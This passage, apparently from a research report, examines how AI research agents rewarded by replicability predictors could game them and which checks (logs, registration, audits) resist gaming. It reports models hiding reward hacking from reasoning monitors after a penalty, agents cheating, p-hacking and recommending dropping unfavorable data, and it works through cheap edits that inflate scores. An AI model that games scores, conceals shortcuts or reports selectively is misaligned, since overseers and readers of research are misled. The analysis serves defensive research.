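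| AI reviewer | Agent's papers, relative to human papers | Human papers after revision | Agent's papers after revision | Papers on limitations, relative to papers on methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.33 | +0.30 | +0.43 | −0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.17 | +0.26 | +0.28 | −0.31 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +0.14 | +0.27 | +0.27 | −0.48 |

People with graduate training in computer science didn't share the AI reviewers' preference for the agent's papers. Two people judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had favored the agent's paper most, without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the agent's in 10 (33.3%). With so few judgments, this difference is compatible with no preference, but it gives no support to the AI reviewers' ranking, even in the pairs where that ranking was clearest.

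The gains from revision probably overstate what the revisions achieved. The team revised papers that had scored poorly, and papers selected for low scores tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody changes a word. But some of the revisions did improve the papers. Human annotators checked 174 criticisms that an author could answer by changing the text and that the reviewers no longer raised after the revision. The revised papers had addressed 81 of them. Optimizing for a reviewer's score can therefore lead to real improvements, especially when the reviewer also identifies specific problems.

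Five revisions did not raise the average scores of papers on limitations and risks. GPT-5.5's average for these papers fell from 5.00 to 4.75, and DeepSeek's also fell. An agent rewarded by such a reviewer might learn to avoid studies that expose failures, since choosing another topic would raise its score more than rewriting would.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also had AI reviewers rate 120 economics papers fabricated by language models. The fabricated papers averaged 1,427 words, about a ninth of the average across all the papers in the experiment. After adjusting for length and field, GPT-4o mini rated them about half a point higher than papers from the 25 top-ranked journals. The adjustment may account for much of this gap, since it raises the fabricated papers' ratings to offset their short length. The other models rated the fabricated papers about the same as or slightly below papers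 from the lowest-ranked quarter of journals.

None of these agents tried many analyses of real data and kept the one with the best score, a behavior that a replicability predictor might encourage. There is still little evidence on that behavior. Baumann and colleagues cite their earlier finding that routine choices in setting up a language model can create or suppress statistical effects. When an agent uses a language model to classify its data, each choice gives it another possible result, but readers of the paper see only the result it reports.

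Agents do cheat in other kinds of research when they can. *Google descubre que su IA hace trampa al intentar resolver problemas matemáticos* (Miranda, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents assigned mathematical problems learned to cheat. A program can often check a mathematical answer immediately, while exposing a false finding in psychology requires a replication.

### A penalty on written reasoning

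Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example of what can happen when training penalizes how a text reads. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (taking a shortcut that earns a high grade without doing the task as intended) affected this reasoning.

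The penalty changed the model's written reasoning more than its behavior. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, with unmentioned ones rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. On these figures, most of the 61% drop came from the model using fewer telltale words about shortcuts it still mentioned. Someone who judged the training by those words would have concluded that the model had improved greatly, when its behavior had got worse.

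For comparison, Google also did a similar training run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty, rather than some other effect of training, probably made the model stop mentioning them when the grader could see the reasoning.

A replicability predictor could create similar pressure on a research agent. If the predictor gives lower scores to papers that describe a result as marginally significant or mention a measure that showed no effect, the agent can raise its score by leaving these details out. The evidence would be just as weak, but readers would be less likely to notice. AI reviewers may already discourage such disclosure, since Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI reviewers gave too much weight to limitations that authors had disclosed themselves.

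The problem could be better or worse for scoring papers than it was in Google's case. Google could check the model's solutions for shortcuts, which gave it a measure of behavior that didn't depend on the reasoning. Someone who scores a finished paper usually has no such record of how the agent got its result, and the replication that would test the result comes much later, if at all. On the other hand, a replicability predictor also responds to cues that reflect the evidence, so an agent can earn a higher score by recruiting more participants, although rewriting a paragraph takes far less work than running a larger study.

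Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who use a text-based replicability predictor to reward an agent can't apply the same rule to the agent's papers, because the predictor scores their text.

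## Which cues a research agent can change

Before rewarding a research agent with a replicability score, a developer should ask how easily the agent can change each cue and whether the change affects the finding's chance of replicating. The most worrying cues are those, such as length, that the agent can change with almost no effort.

In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, a research agent spent about 17 hours and $114 on each project. Paying the 288 participants cost about another $4,500, or roughly $16 each. Rewriting a paragraph or running one more analysis would use only a small part of the $114, whereas doubling the sample would cost thousands of dollars.

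The system used the same participants in all three of its studies, although its own power analysis for the third had given a required sample of 566. If 566 people would have given 80% power, the 277 with usable data gave about 50%.

### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the branch of computer science that studies how people change their features to get a better result from a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of a school that selects students. Children whose parents own more books do better at school, so the number of books at home should be a useful cue. But parents who know that the school counts books can buy more and leave them unread.

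Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant can then change some features at a cost, and does so if acceptance is worth more than that cost. Jury wants to judge Contestant by the original features, so it has to allow for the changes in advance. Suppose that strong students come from homes with at least 100 books, and that every family would buy up to 50 more to get a child admitted. A school that requires 150 books will then admit the right students, although some families will have bought up to 50 books only to meet the requirement.

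The higher cutoff works only because books cost money. If they were free, every family could reach 150, and no cutoff would separate strong students from weak ones. Similarly, a research agent can change its paper's wording with almost no effort, so the wording would reveal little about whether the findings will replicate.

Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the classifier secret is not a robust solution either, because outsiders can often work out how it behaves from its decisions. An agent may see thousands of a predictor's scores during training, which gives it plenty to learn from.

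In this game, Jury gains nothing if Contestant becomes a better student. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which also changes the true outcome. Its example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get the job also become more skilled. If good programmers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions raise an applicant's score but not their skill. Contributions and skill would be correlated among past applicants in both cases.

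They measure improvement as the average true outcome after people respond to the classifier minus the average before. The classifier encourages improvement if the difference is positive and gaming otherwise. For a replicability predictor, the true outcome is whether the finding replicates.

### Ten cues compared

An agent can change most cues by rewriting the paper, choosing what to report, choosing an easier question or doing the study differently.

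| Cue | Kind of change | What the agent would do | Cost | Effect on the chance of replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rewriting | Edit sentences | Very low | None |
| Length | Rewriting | Cut or add text | Very low | None, unless replicators lose details they need |
| Interaction framed as a main effect | Rewriting | Describe the finding differently | Very low | None, if replicators run the same test |
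| Reported p-value | Reporting | Try more analyses and report the best | Low | None |
| Reported p-value | Study | Collect more data | High | Higher among significant findings |
| Sample size | Study | Recruit more participants | High (about $16 each in the example above) | Higher among significant findings |
| Effect type tested | Question | Test a main effect instead of an interaction | Low | Usually higher, but for a different finding |
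| Subfield or topic | Question | Study something else | Low to moderate | Higher or lower, for a different finding |
| Journal | Other | Name another journal or copy its style | Low | None |
| Author record | Other | Add a well-known co-author | Moderate | None, unless the co-author improves the study |
| Facts about the replicating team | Other | Nothing, since others choose the team | – | Possible, but outside the agent's control |

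Journals differ in how well their findings replicate. According to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, the highest replication rate in the Open Science Collaboration's project was 53%, for cognitive studies in *Psychological Science*, compared with 36% overall. If that journal's editors were better at choosing reliable studies, its name is evidence about the reliability of papers they accepted, but not of a manuscript that an agent has merely formatted for the journal.

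Wu, Yang and Uzzi associate an author's longer record of publications and citations with a higher likelihood of replication. An agent can't build such a record quickly, but the people who run it could add an eminent colleague as an author. This would make the finding more likely to replicate only if the colleague also improved the study.

Facts about the replicating team are the hardest for an agent to exploit, because nobody has chosen the team when the agent writes the paper. A predictor that gives immediate rewards can't use these facts either, but Altmejd and colleagues' predictions were no less accurate without them.

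### Rewriting the paper

Herzenstein and colleagues published regression coefficients that can be used to estimate how far rewriting might move a score. The log-odds of replication were 0.467 higher with one standard deviation more quantifiers, such as "each" and "all", and 0.425 higher with one standard deviation fewer positive-emotion words, such as "strong" and "support".

A scorer that added these two effects would give a study with average wording the overall success rate of 42%, or log-odds of −0.323. An agent could then change "The strong results support the hypothesis" to "Each of the two results fits the hypothesis", and make similar edits until both word counts had moved by one standard deviation. This would raise the log-odds to −0.323 + 0.467 + 0.425 = 0.569, and the score to 64%. The study's real chance of replicating would not change, because the participants, data and p-value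 would be the same.

This example is hypothetical, since nobody is known to use such a scorer. The two coefficients come from separate regressions, so their effects may not be additive, and neither is significant after correction for multiple tests. A real text model uses many more features, which could make these edits less effective but would also give an agent more edits to try.

Herzenstein and colleagues warn that the link between language and replication may change, perhaps because their findings become known. They also suggest that reviewers of vague papers ask for more detail, such as when a result holds and how it relates to earlier work. An author who adds this detail makes the paper more useful, but an agent could get the same word counts just by adding "when" and "which" to the text.

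Complex writing, another sign of quality, may already have become less reliable in a similar way. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They used software to detect which abstracts a language model had probably helped to write, and measured complexity by the length of words and sentences. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers classed as written without a language model, but with a lower chance among those classed as written with one.

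Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal for promotional language, and also for writing complexity when they used reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference as the outcome instead of publication. Their explanation is that complex prose used to take effort, so it was some evidence of how well the authors knew the subject, but a language model can now produce it for any paper.

The evidence is observational, and the researchers say they can't rule out every other explanation. Authors who relied on language models in 2023 and 2024 may have differed from those who didn't, and the detection software misses text that people edited heavily. Publication is also a different outcome from replication. Still, text-based predictors learn mostly from papers published before language models were in common use, so after this reversal they could give a higher score for a feature that now accompanies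 weaker work.

An agent can also easily describe an interaction as a main effect. Suppose that in the breathing-exercise experiment, the exercise helps only anxious students. The agent could title the paper "Breathing exercises improve test scores" and mention the comparison with calm students only in the results section. A predictor that identifies interactions from the text might then miss this one, but the edit wouldn't change the chance that the original test replicates.

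The chance does change if the agent replaces the test itself, for example by dropping the comparison and claiming only that the exercise helps anxious students. In a balanced experiment, the standard error of the interaction is √2 times that of the effect among anxious students. If a replication has a 50% chance of confirming the interaction, it has a 79% chance of confirming the simpler claim. The higher score would be justified, but the paper would no longer show that the exercise works better for anxious students than for calm ones.

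### Choosing what to report

A low p-value can come from collecting more data or from running more analyses. Suppose two papers each report p = 0.004. One describes a single planned test with 400 participants. The other was produced by an agent that recruited 100 participants, ran 60 analyses and reported the lowest p-value. If there is no effect, a single planned test has a 0.4% chance of producing a p-value this low, while 60 independent analyses have a 21% chance of producing at least one. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real figure would be lower than 21%, but still far above 0.4%. A predictor that uses only the p-value gives both papers the same score.

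People who work with an AI agent can also run extra analyses with little effort. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff analyze A/B tests, which are experiments that compare two versions of a product. Some users asked the agent whether any seven-day period had a significant result, or whether they could justify leaving out a particular date. In several sessions, the agent itself recommended removing days with unfavorable readings.

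If a change has no effect, checking each week of a four-week test separately still gives a 19% chance of at least one week with p < 0.05. Searching all 22 overlapping seven-day periods raises the chance further.

A reader can't easily detect such choices in the final report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different personas. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, which tended to match their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analyzed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of human researchers with different ideologies. An independent AI review of the methods passed 86% of the agents' reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%.

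These results don't show how many of the findings would replicate. If an agent gets its result by picking out a chance pattern, the result will probably disappear in new data. But if two analyses differ systematically, for example because one adjusts for income and the other doesn't, each could produce its original result again when replicators follow its method. Both findings would then count as successful replications even if they contradicted each other, so a replicability score can't show which analysis is right.

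Agents vary a lot in how readily they select results. The frontier agents in *Inference after coding agents* (2026) refused to do it in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result that best fitted the hypothesis. The estimates hardly moved. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the first agent reversed its overall verdict and planned its analyses less explicitly. The instruction would therefore have changed a predictor's input much more if that input included the conclusion than if it included only the estimates.

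*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no sign that its agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing, based on a review of everything they wrote and all the code they committed in two case studies. Seven of 11 people had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the agents gave up their initial, more marketable claims in favor of negative results. Two papers are a small sample, and these agents were not rewarded for scoring well on a replicability predictor. Training with such a reward could make selective reporting more common, particularly since the usual definition of replication success gives no credit for a negative result.

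### Choosing an easier question

Altmejd and colleagues expected scientists to change their behavior if editors began to use a replicability model, and thought some of the changes would be good. Interactions have a lower predicted chance of replication in their model, so scientists might stop looking for them. The team thinks this could be an improvement if researchers' samples have been too small to find interactions reliably. Scientists who still wanted to study an interaction could recruit more people, which should also raise the predicted chance of replication.

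The team expects other kinds of gaming to be harmless, although some, such as everyone shortening their papers, could make the model less accurate. It calls some kinds "truly unwanted" and discusses authors' gender and seniority in this context. If a model used these features, research teams would have a reason to choose colleagues for their effect on the score.

Doctors want to know which patients benefit from a drug, and teachers want to know which children a reading program helps. These are questions about interactions, so an agent that tested only main effects could not answer them. It would have a better replication record, but the score would not reflect the questions it left unanswered.

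The same applies to whole topics. Suppose a predictor gives 0.85 to another demonstration that people forget long lists more easily than short ones, and 0.35 to a study of a new treatment for depression. An agent that maximizes this score will study lists, even though a test of the treatment could be far more valuable. The 0.85 may be accurate, but replicability measures how reliable an answer is, and people also care whether the question was worth asking.

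Choosing safe topics counts as improvement under Miller and colleagues' definition if the outcome is whether the agent's next finding replicates, because it raises the agent's average success rate. It would not count if the agent had to study a fixed list of hypotheses, because the agent could not swap a hard hypothesis for an easy one.

Negative results are an extreme case of this problem. All three studies in *Closing the Empirical Loop* found little or no relationship between the variables they compared. For example, people with more vivid mental imagery showed no greater carryover from one trial to the next, which challenges the idea that imagery and perception share mechanisms. A paper that reports no effect can't succeed under the usual criterion for replication. An agent rewarded by that criterion would learn to avoid questions whose answer might be "no", or to leave such answers unreported.

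Similar avoidance can harm the people a classifier is supposed to help. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about software that assesses risk in child welfare. If the software uses a family's history with public services, parents may avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of being labeled high-risk, which improves their score but deprives their children of help they need. If a replicability predictor gives low scores to small samples, an agent might likewise avoid studying rare diseases to keep its scores up.

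Avoiding topics that score poorly does more harm when the predictor is inaccurate. For example, the 2023 text model gave developmental psychology a low score, which rose notably when Mottelson and Kontogiorgos rebuilt the model. An agent rewarded by the original version might have given up research on children because of the model's flaws, without making its own findings any more replicable.

### Recruiting more participants

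Sample size is the clearest example of a cue that an agent should be encouraged to change, because a larger sample costs money and usually makes a significant finding more trustworthy. It makes real effects easier to detect, so a larger share of the findings that pass the significance test are true. But if an exercise has no effect on test scores, a properly run study has a 5% chance of a false positive whether it includes 50 students or 5,000.

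Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. With a 5% false-positive rate, 40 of the 800 false hypotheses will give significant results. If the studies have 30% power, they will detect 60 of the true effects, and 60 of the 100 significant findings (60%) will be true. If they have 90% power, they will detect 180 true effects with the same 40 false positives, so 180 of the 220 significant findings (82%) will be true.

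The chance of replication also rises. If every replication has 90% power for true effects, and false positives replicate 2.5% of the time, 55% of significant findings from the smaller studies will replicate, compared with 74% from the larger ones.

Raising power from 30% to 90% takes about five times as many participants. At $16 each, going from 100 to 510 participants would add more than $6,000 to the cost of a study, far more than the $114 the agent spent on an entire project.

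The benefit also depends on some of the tested hypotheses being true. If an agent tests only null hypotheses, like the one that ran 100 such tests in an earlier example, every positive result is false, whatever the sample size. The predictor would still give the agent a higher score for recruiting more people, because it learned from a literature in which some of the effects studied with larger samples were true.

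An agent can also change the reported sample size without recruiting more participants. If 100 people each complete 300 trials, a paper can truthfully report 30,000 observations. Software that extracts sample sizes might pick up the larger number, since Wu, Nivargi and colleagues' program often mislabeled other numbers as sample sizes. Sample size is therefore hard to change only if the predictor gets the actual number of participants.

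### When a score leads to honest work

A score can encourage honest work even if cheating is the quickest way to raise each cue. Kleinberg and Raghavan show this with a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying improves both, while cheating on the test or copying the homework improves only one.

Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to the test score and two to the homework score, while an hour of cheating adds three points to the test and an hour of copying adds three to the homework. To match one hour of studying, a dishonest student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. Studying is quicker, so a teacher who weights the test and the homework suitably can get the student to only study.

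If cheating and copying each added five points an hour, the student could match an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each and use the other 12 minutes to raise the scores further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the teacher then can't get the student to study at all, however the two parts are weighted. More complicated grading rules don't help either, as long as a student with better scores on both parts never gets a lower grade.

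Suppose a predictor uses the p-value and the sample size. Recruiting 300 more people would cost a research agent about $4,700 and would improve both cues if the effect is real. The agent could get an equally low p-value by running more analyses for a few dollars, and could falsely report a larger sample for free. As long as nobody checks, cheating costs perhaps a thousandth as much as recruiting, and no weighting of the two cues would make recruiting the better option.

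If someone checks the number of participants, a research agent can improve the sample-size cue only by recruiting more people, which also tends to lower the p-value when the effect is real. A predictor that gives enough weight to verified sample size could therefore encourage honest work, even though p-values remain easy to manipulate.

Kleinberg and Raghavan are too pessimistic in assuming that cheating can replace honest effort without limit. An agent will eventually run out of useful edits to a paper, and if its score could still rise at that point, it might spend money on participants. They also assume that the agent finds the best strategy, but an agent early in training won't have found it yet.

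A cue with no effect on replication can also encourage better research if doing good work is the easiest way to change it. Miller and colleagues prove this for a simple case with three quantities. In terms of research, X could be the quality of the method, Y the replicability of the finding and Z the wording of the paper. Quality affects replicability, which in turn affects wording, and the classifier sees only the wording:

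Y = X + noise, Z = Y + noise

The cost of changing X and Z by amounts a and b is ½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), with the constants scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The agent's best response is to change quality by −C₁₂, and replicability changes by the same amount on average.

The effect of rewarding good wording on research quality depends on the sign of C₁₂. If better methods make good wording easier to produce, C₁₂ is negative and rewarding the wording improves the research. This may be true for a careful, honest human author, who can write "all measures showed the effect" only after finding that they did. If C₁₂ is zero, quality stays the same. If it is positive, for example because polishing takes time from the experiment, quality falls. A language model can write that all measures showed the effect about any dataset, so C₁₂ is probably close to zero for a research agent.

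To choose the right cues, then, a developer has to know how much effort each one takes to change and which ones affect replicability. Miller and colleagues prove that the causal knowledge is unavoidable, because any general method for designing classifiers that encourage improvement could also be used to discover the causal relationships between the features and the outcome. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) finds that even when a developer knows those relationships, a suitable classifier can be hard to compute. It also examines people who know only part of how the classifier works, because their beliefs about it affect where they put their effort.

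The data behind current predictors don't show whether changing a cue would change replicability. Altmejd and colleagues warn that changing research practices in response to their correlations "may have unknown consequences". For instance, unpaid participants are linked to failed replications, so an agent could decide to pay everyone, at considerable expense. If payment makes participants more attentive, the findings should become more reliable. If a lack of payment is only a sign of the field, paying them will raise the predicted score without making the findings more reliable. To find out, researchers would have to pay participants in a random half of a set of otherwise similar studies and then replicate all of them.

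## Checks that make cues harder to fake

A developer can remove the cues that an agent can easily change, check the others against records the agent doesn't control, replicate some of the agent's findings, keep updating the predictor, or hide it. Nobody seems to have tested any of these safeguards on a research agent rewarded by a replicability predictor. The evidence for some of them comes from related problems, such as scoring people by their phone use, and others have only been argued for.

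### Leaving out movable cues

Removing wording, length, journal and author record from a predictor should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Altmejd and colleagues' random forest lost about 0.07 of AUC when it used only the original p-value and effect size, and Herzenstein and colleagues' model lost 0.03 without the text. But both reduced models still used the p-value, which an agent can lower by running more analyses. Neither team reports how well a model does with neither the text nor the p-value.

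Removing a cue also fails if other features carry the same information, as they did for subfield in Altmejd and colleagues' random forest. The same could happen with length. Suppose the number of references correlates at 0.8 with length and has no other link to replication. If a linear model would have given length a weight of −0.20, it gives references a weight of −0.16 once length is removed (with both on a standardized scale). An agent can then raise its score by deleting references. A predictor that uses the full text is even harder to fix, because length can be inferred from the text.

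Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, point out that dropping some features from a model treats those features as effortless to manipulate and the rest as impossible to manipulate. They propose weighting each feature by how hard it is to change. If a score gives a feature the weight β, and changing the feature by an amount a takes effort equal to ½ca², the best response is a = β/c, so at equal weights people change the easiest features most. The researchers choose the weights that will predict best after everyone has responded this way.

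The team tested this on 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how they used their phones, and some could earn money if it classified them as, for example, having a high income. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to manipulate than its variability. When participants knew the scoring rule, standard models' predictive performance fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for the adjusted models.

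Rewriting takes a research agent almost no effort, so the method would give wording a weight near zero, which is much the same as leaving it out. The method is also unsuitable for sample size, because it assumes that changing a feature does not change the true outcome.

### Recomputing the statistics

A second program can calculate the p-value from the raw data, so the predictor doesn't have to rely on the number in the paper. This would catch an agent that reports 0.06 as 0.005.

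Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tested how well language models reanalyze published studies. For each of 180 studies from SCORE, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, a plainly worded claim and a dataset, but not the original code. The model had to choose an analysis, write the code and run it. It did this five times per study, for at most $5 each time, and they averaged the five effect sizes and took a majority vote on the conclusion. For 82 of the studies, they could compare the results with reanalyses by human researchers.

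| Agreement with the original paper | Model, 169 studies | Model, 82 studies | Humans, same 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 (Cohen's d) | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 50% | 65% | 66% |

The model produced no usable effect size for the other 11 studies. It did better on the 82 because most of them came with the original data. The figures imply it matched only about 9% of the effect sizes in the remaining 87 studies. More of those had only data from a later replication, so some mismatches may be findings that did not hold up in new data. The human analysts were also free to run their own analyses, so the table doesn't show that the model is more accurate than they are.

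In nine of 6,300 runs, the model reported a rank-sum statistic of 15 from five participants as a z-value, which produced an effect size of about 40,000. The team excluded these runs and 11 other extreme ones.

A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Even in the subset with mostly original data, the model missed the published effect size by more than 0.05 in 60% of studies, and human analysts missed it by that much in 72%. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. The agents it tested got the sign of a coefficient right in 75% to 91% of cases, while always guessing "positive" would have been right in 68%. Many discrepancies arose because the original paper left out a detail, such as which code in the data stood for Democrats.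 For 25% to 32% of coefficients, two runs by the same agent differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

A research agent can be required to submit its code, which avoids most of this ambiguity. If the same code on the same data gives a different p-value than the paper reports, the paper is wrong. The checking program should not see the reported results, because the agents in early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system often copied them.

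Rerunning the agent's code won't reveal that it tried 59 other analyses first. An independent reanalysis might help, because a result found by searching is less likely to appear in an analysis that somebody else chose. Holtdirk and colleagues' model seemed to choose its analyses independently, since removing the methods section left its match rate at 24%. But if an agent reran an experiment until it got a significant result by chance, the pattern is in the data, and any sensible analysis will find it. Holtdirk and colleagues also warn that authors may start optimizing their papers to pass automated checks.

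### Registering the plan

A predictor could take the main test and the planned sample size from the study's registration, a dated plan that researchers file before they collect data. An agent that had planned to compare all students would then get no credit for an effect it found only among left-handed ones. The final number of participants should come from the recruitment platform's payment records, because an agent could register a plan to recruit 500 people and then recruit only 100. Using these records would also stop it from presenting 30,000 trials as a sample size.

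An agent can file a plan with little effort, but it would have to run a second study to get credit for an unexpected discovery. Registration also achieves little unless somebody compares the paper with the plan. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) cites a project that checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that 58 reported outcomes different from those in their protocols. Software could make this comparison for every paper. An agent could still register 100 studies and submit only the one that worked, so the developer needs the complete list of its registrations. No published predictor seems to have used registrations this way, so the case for doing so rests on argument.

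### Logging every analysis

A complete log shows how many analyses an agent ran to get a p-value. If an agent reports p = 0.004 after 60 analyses of the same question, the simplest correction multiplies the p-value by 60, which gives 0.24. On Vu and Faridani's curve for psychology, that would lower the forecast from about 0.45 to less than 0.16. The correction is too harsh when the analyses overlap, and it could discourage an agent from checking whether a result is robust. A developer can avoid this by correcting only for analyses that the agent could have reported as its main result.

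The share of significant tests in the log also helps show how many of an agent's hypotheses are true. If none are, about 5% of its tests will be significant, compared with 10% if a fifth are true and its studies have 30% power. A developer who sees a rate close to 5% should distrust all of that agent's findings, however small their p-values.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether logs help auditors find flaws in machine-learning research done by two AI systems. They first showed that the systems use test scores to choose between projects. They gave each system five candidate projects and swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training results had the best test score. One system, The AI Scientist v2, picked that project in 49% of trials after the swap and in none before it.

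The team then had a language model look for four kinds of flaws, testing it on 200 projects for each kind, half of them flawed. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For selective reporting of the best result, the share of cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%, with false alarms in 27% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had this flaw, only about 22% of those the model flagged would have it, so a person would have to check each one. The model was from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the team had planted some of the flaws, and those may be easier to find than flaws an agent tries to hide.

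The software environment should record every command rather than rely on the agent to report its own work, because auditors cannot find analyses that are missing from the log. Even then, an agent could look at a graph, notice the one group that differs and test only that group. The log would contain one analysis, although the agent had in effect compared every group. Withholding the data until the agent has registered its plan would prevent this.

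### Replicating some of the findings

Real replications measure the outcome that the predictor only estimates. They are too expensive to run for every claim, but occasional ones could work as audits.

Suppose gaming a claim raises its reward by 0.2, a gamed claim fails replication 75% of the time, and a failed replication carries a penalty of 1. If a developer audits a share q of claims, the expected penalty for gaming is 0.75q, so gaming lowers the expected reward when q is above about 27%. The 75% is Vu and Faridani's estimate of how often a result at p = 0.05 in experimental economics fails in a replication of the same size.

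A larger penalty allows fewer audits. The costs below assume $4,500 per replication, roughly what the participants cost in *Closing the Empirical Loop*.

| Penalty for a failed replication | Share of claims to audit | Audit cost per claim submitted | Gamed claims per penalty, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | $1,200 | 5 |
| 2 | 13.3% | $600 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.3% | $240 | 25 |
| 10 | 2.7% | $120 | 50 |

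The size of the penalty is limited because honest claims often fail too. By the same estimates, an economics result at p = 0.01 fails to replicate 60% of the time. In every row of the table, an agent loses an average of 0.16 on an honest claim of this kind, nearly as much as the 0.20 it loses on a gamed one. With a penalty of 10, the whole loss comes from the 1.6% of honest claims that are audited and fail to replicate. An agent could reduce its losses by avoiding hard questions. One failed replication is also weak evidence that the original effect was absent. If audits are rare, an agent in training would also game dozens of claims before it was first penalized.

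The 27% also assumes that an agent risks no penalty if it doesn't game a claim. If an honest claim would fail 60% of the time, gaming adds only 15 percentage points to the risk. With a penalty of 1, auditing every claim would then raise the agent's expected penalty by 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 it gains by gaming. The penalty would have to be 5 to bring the share of claims that must be audited back to 27%. If the agent only rewords a finding it would have submitted anyway, the chance of failure doesn't change, so no fixed penalty will deter it.

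A penalty that depends on the score solves this problem in theory. The agent's reward for each claim is the predictor's score, s. For audited claims, the developer adds (R − s)/q, where R is 1 if the finding replicates and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the fraction of claims audited. The agent's average reward then equals the true chance of replication, whatever the score. For example, suppose a claim has a true chance of 0.25 and a score of 0.6, and the developer audits 5% of claims. An audited failure subtracts 12 from the reward and an audited success adds 8, so auditing lowers the average reward per claim by 0.35, from 0.6 to 0.25. If the agent rewrites the paper and raises the score to 0.8, its average reward is still 0.25.

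The drawback is that the reward is noisy. In this example, the reward for a single claim has a standard deviation of about 2.5, so measuring the agent's average reward to within 0.1 would take roughly 600 claims. The rule also requires the developer to pick claims at random. Altmejd and colleagues suggest that an editor could demand a replication whenever the predicted chance of success is below 0.7, but an agent could avoid this by raising its score to 0.71.

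Barnett and colleagues simulated much rarer audits in a model of 100 competing laboratories. The laboratories that published the most spawned new ones, and those that put in less effort published more papers and more false positives. Without audits, the false-positive rate rose to its maximum in all but 0.2% of simulations. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented this in 95% of simulations, at a cost of about $169 per published paper.

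That share is far below 27% because the simulated audits were more powerful than single replications. The auditors examined a laboratory's whole record of at least 50 papers, knew exactly how many of its findings were false, and closed it if its false-positive rate was in the worst third. Most of the benefit depended on assuming that audited laboratories and their relatives would work harder afterwards. A developer could likewise judge an agent on many replications together, but it would take about 100 to distinguish fairly reliably between an honest agent whose claims fail 60% of the time and one whose claims fail 75% of the time. With only 20 replications, the first would have about 12 failures and the second about 15, with a standard deviation of around 2 in both cases.

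### Retraining the predictor

Published predictors were trained on human papers, and the cues they learned may not hold for papers written by agents. Complex writing was a good sign in human-written manuscripts but a bad one in those written with a language model's help. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal with two narrower measures, syllables per word and the share of participial clauses. Their data end in June 2024, so the pattern may be different for current agents. A given p-value may also mean less in an agent's paper than in a human one. A predictor could also make the opposite error and score an agent's sound paper badly only because it doesn't read like the human papers that replicated.

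Retraining the predictor on agents' papers could correct this, but only if the papers are labeled with real replication outcomes. If the developer labels them with the old predictor's scores, the new predictor will learn the old one's mistakes. In the Center for Open Science's competition, forecasts improved after teams received 132 replication outcomes for claims similar to the test claims. Replicating 132 of an agent's studies at $4,500 each would cost about $600,000 and could take most of a year, during which the agent may find new ways to raise its score.

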